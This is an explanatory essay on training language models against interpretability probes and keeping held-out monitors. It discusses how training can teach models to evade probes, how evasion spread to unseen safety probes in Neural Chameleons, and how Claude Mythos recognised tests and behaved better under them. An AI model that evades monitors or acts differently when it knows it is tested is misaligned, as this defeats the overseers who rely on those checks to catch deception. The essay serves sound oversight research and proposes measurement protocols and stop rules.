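Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about language models, but describes a different kind of system, modeled on human compassion, to which their argument wouldn't directly apply. Believing that a distant friend is suffering is enough to make people feel bad, so the brain's reward system must somehow have access to the brain's beliefs. Byrnes argues that evolution in effect uses interpretability in training, yet people's beliefs about their friends mostly remain accurate.

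The explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions fail. Desires change in response to reward. As a simplification, Byrnes treats desires as a linear function of beliefs, so that the value of a plan is

V = d · h

where h represents what the system believes about the plan and d holds its desires. Suppose the first entry of h tracks profit and the second tracks deception. An honest plan is (1, 0), a deceptive one is (1, 1), and at first d = (1, 0), so both have a value of 1. Now a probe reads the second entry and subtracts 3 from the reward for the deceptive plan, which leaves −2. Learning moves d to (1, −3), which gives both plans their correct values. The belief vector for the deceptive plan is still (1, 1), and the probe still detects the deception.

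A language model has no such division, because the same weights produce both the activations and the words, and one gradient updates them all. Training could therefore lower the probe's penalty by changing h so that the probe misses the deception.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction saying that the separation doesn't prevent the system from learning to evade the probe. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, and only one of them sets off the probe. If the system happens to try the other, it gets the full reward and becomes more likely to try that plan again. It could also reach such a plan gradually, if plans that partly evade the probe earn a partial reward. The separation does stop the reward from directly creating an undetectable plan by rewriting the beliefs that the probe reads, and Byrnes still considers this a large advantage.

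Byrnes doesn't think the human version is very robust either. People can learn to turn their attention away from whatever triggers an unpleasant social reaction. Their beliefs about the situation stay accurate but stop affecting what they want.

Reinforcement learning on a language model falls between the two cases. It sends no gradient through the probe, but it still updates the weights that produce the activations, and in Wong and colleagues' experiments the probe's readings drifted. Goodfire's frozen copy is closer to Byrnes's design, because training can't alter the activations that the reward depends on. However, the copy's activations show only how the original model represents the text, not what the trained model represents internally. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested using gradient routing to apply interpretability-based rewards only to the weights responsible for desires. Nobody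 knows whether a language model has such weights, or whether developers could create them without making it much less capable.

### Whether monitors fail together

A held-out monitor is useful only if it can catch what the training monitor misses. If each misses 10% of cases and the misses are unrelated, both miss 1% of cases. If they miss the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing. Nanda expects the misses to be at least partly independent. A nonlinear probe might still work when linear ones fail, a tool that answers questions about activations might still work when probes fail, and probes for other concepts might not be affected.

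*Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to evade probes for harmless concepts, such as text in Finnish, also evaded safety probes it had never encountered. This is a reason for caution, because it shows that probe failures can spread across concepts. But the researchers deliberately trained the model to evade probes, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary penalty would cause this.

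The type of training may matter too. One reader of Nanda's essay guessed that reinforcement learning would damage more probes than backpropagation through a single probe, which can easily defeat that probe alone. Nanda pointed out that developers have used reward models for years, that these are much like linear probes on the last layer, and that interpretability still seems to work. But a reward model is usually a separate network that reads its own activations, so its long use is little evidence about probes on the model in training. In Wong and colleagues' work, the drift in readings was concentrated around the probed layer, which is some evidence that damage can stay local.

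### Whether refitting protects or destroys probing

Nanda worries more about probes that developers refit during training than about frozen ones. After training against a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new one that works. If they keep refitting the probe, training may eventually favour activations that no probe can read. But Nanda concedes that refitting probably also makes training against a probe more effective.

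The experiments so far go against this worry, since fresh probes still worked after training against adaptive ones. Their AUROC for dishonesty was 0.98 or 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents this as evidence against a categorical ban, but leaves open what would happen under stronger optimisation. The runs were too short to rule out the eventual failure Nanda has in mind.

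A proposal in the comments on both essays makes the disagreement more precise. Instead of refitting the probe between steps, developers could treat the fitting itself as part of the network's computation and send gradients through it. For a simple probe based on the average activations μ₁ of harmful texts and μ₀ of harmless ones, the score would be

s(h) = (μ₁ − μ₀) · ( h − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 )

In the earlier example with four texts, the averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so the harmful text at (2, 1) scores 1. Adding (−1.6, 0.8) to every activation moves the text and both averages by the same amount, so the score is still 1. Rotating all the activations together also leaves the score unchanged, so training gains nothing from the shifts and rotations that defeat a frozen probe.

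As with adaptive probes, the network can still lower its scores by bringing μ₁ and μ₀ together or by writing different answers. If the penalty is applied to a fixed set of texts, the network can't write different answers, so the penalty could destroy linear probing, as Nanda fears. The network might still keep the distinction in a nonlinear form, as the proposal's author acknowledges. The experiments with adaptive probes penalised newly written answers, so their good results may not carry over to training on fixed texts.

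### Whether interpretability can be a final check

Banning monitors from training protects interpretability for use as a final check, so the ban's value depends on how good that check is. In February 2026, Nanda considered this question unsettled and knew of no lie detector worth trusting. Two months earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team had announced it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress directly.

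By the end of 2026, companies were relying on these tools much more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that starts with activation probes. A model then reviews activity, an investigative agent and further automated investigation follow, and people respond at the end. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that should help safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

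The alternatives to internal monitors may be getting worse. According to Lindsey, OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade, and that the limits of many are poorly understood. An imperfect reading of a model's activations is more useful to an overseer when the model's text reveals less. This strengthens the case for keeping some internal monitors out of training, even though none of them can certify a model as safe.

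*The Story So Far* reports that, in Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos, a probe indicated that the model recognised it was in a test 8% to 17% of the time. Suppressing the corresponding activations modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, so the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. But nobody could tell how much of the awareness the suppression had removed, so nobody knew how the model would behave with none.

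In the other case, Anthropic suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code, hoping to make the model less aggressive, but it became more aggressive. The model had apparently been using those features to recognise actions it shouldn't take. A training penalty on the same features could have penalised caution, and a developer who watched only the features would have counted the result as an improvement.

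### Changing regularisation to make networks readable

A different objection comes from an older exchange. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was looking for ways to get a network to report what it knows. A reader suspected that two common regularisers, weight decay and dropout, make networks harder to interpret by spreading concepts over many neurons, and asked whether developers could train models differently to make them easier to interpret.

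The Center was open to changing the training but wary of changing the regularisation, because the latter could make the model perform much worse. Neurons that mix several concepts might work better. If so, developers would be reluctant to use a weaker model without them, and a method meant to hold up in the worst case would have to handle them. The reader answered that performance and readability need not conflict, citing work that had reproduced dropout's benefits using an added penalty and noise in the gradients instead.

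Later experiments support both sides. Weight sparsity was very inefficient, while sparse attention raised average loss very little. A general sparsity penalty doesn't reward a network for evading a particular harmfulness or deception probe, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to it much less directly. The monitors still need checking after training because the penalty may have changed the layout of the network's computation.

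The Center also worried that if a tool needs a very complicated interpretation to extract knowledge from a network, people will struggle to judge whether the structure it finds is real or just what they hoped to see. Monitors held out for final checks therefore need to be tested against known behaviour, because a plausible explanation of the activations is not enough.

### What to reserve, what to measure and when to stop

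Developers who decide to train on internals can still keep some monitors out of training. It is most important to reserve monitors for deception and for awareness of being tested, where outputs are least informative. The reserved monitors should differ from the training monitor in labelled data, layer and method, since a second linear probe fitted to the same texts is likely to miss the same cases. A tool that translates activations into text is a useful addition. If that tool uses a copy of the model under investigation, developers should also use one built from a different model where they can.

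A monitor kept out of the loss still influences which model is produced if developers use its scores to choose between checkpoints. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints this way applies up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of selection for models that score well on the monitor. Developers should choose checkpoints with other tests and consult the reserved monitors at points they fixed in advance. If a bad score leads them to change the method and train again, they have started to select on that monitor too and need another they haven't used.

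Before training with a penalty, developers should record how often the model misbehaves, how much of the misbehaviour each monitor catches, how often each one raises false alarms, and how well the model performs its ordinary tasks. They should keep the original checkpoint and train a control without the penalty. Afterwards, they should repeat the measurements on the penalised model and the control, with people or an independent judge deciding which answers are bad.

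The most informative number is the share of the trained model's remaining bad answers that the reserved monitors catch, especially those the training monitor misses. A high AUROC on a fixed set of old texts can't replace it. If penalised training works, few bad answers will remain, so the estimate will be rough. Catching 18 out of 20, for example, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. Developers may therefore have to search hard for prompts that still bring the behaviour out. In deployment, where developers often use probes to choose which conversations to examine more closely, reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged conversations.

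| Misbehaviour, compared with the control | Reserved monitors on the remaining bad answers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly lower | Catch about as much as in the control | Continue, with further checks at fixed points |
| Clearly lower | Catch clearly less | Pause, and find out whether refit probes recover the loss |
| About the same, while the training monitor's reading falls | Catch about as much | Stop, because training is defeating its own monitor |
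| About the same, while the training monitor's reading falls | Catch clearly less | Stop and return to the original checkpoint, because the evasion has spread |

Developers should set the margins for "clearly" before they see the results, using the variation between several control runs. They should also stop if ordinary performance falls below a preset limit or if the bad answers have only turned into broken text. When a reserved monitor fails, adding it to the loss may lower its reading, but developers can then no longer use it as an independent check, which the failure has shown they need.

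Some training can improve monitoring without using a monitor at all. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for written reasoning C that is informative about its output Y, as measured by the mutual information

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H is uncertainty, so the reward is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models with no such damage, it also helped both text monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses. Because no monitor supplies the reward, developers can keep all of theirs for checking the result. They would still have to check, since reasoning can predict an answer well and leave out why the model gave it.
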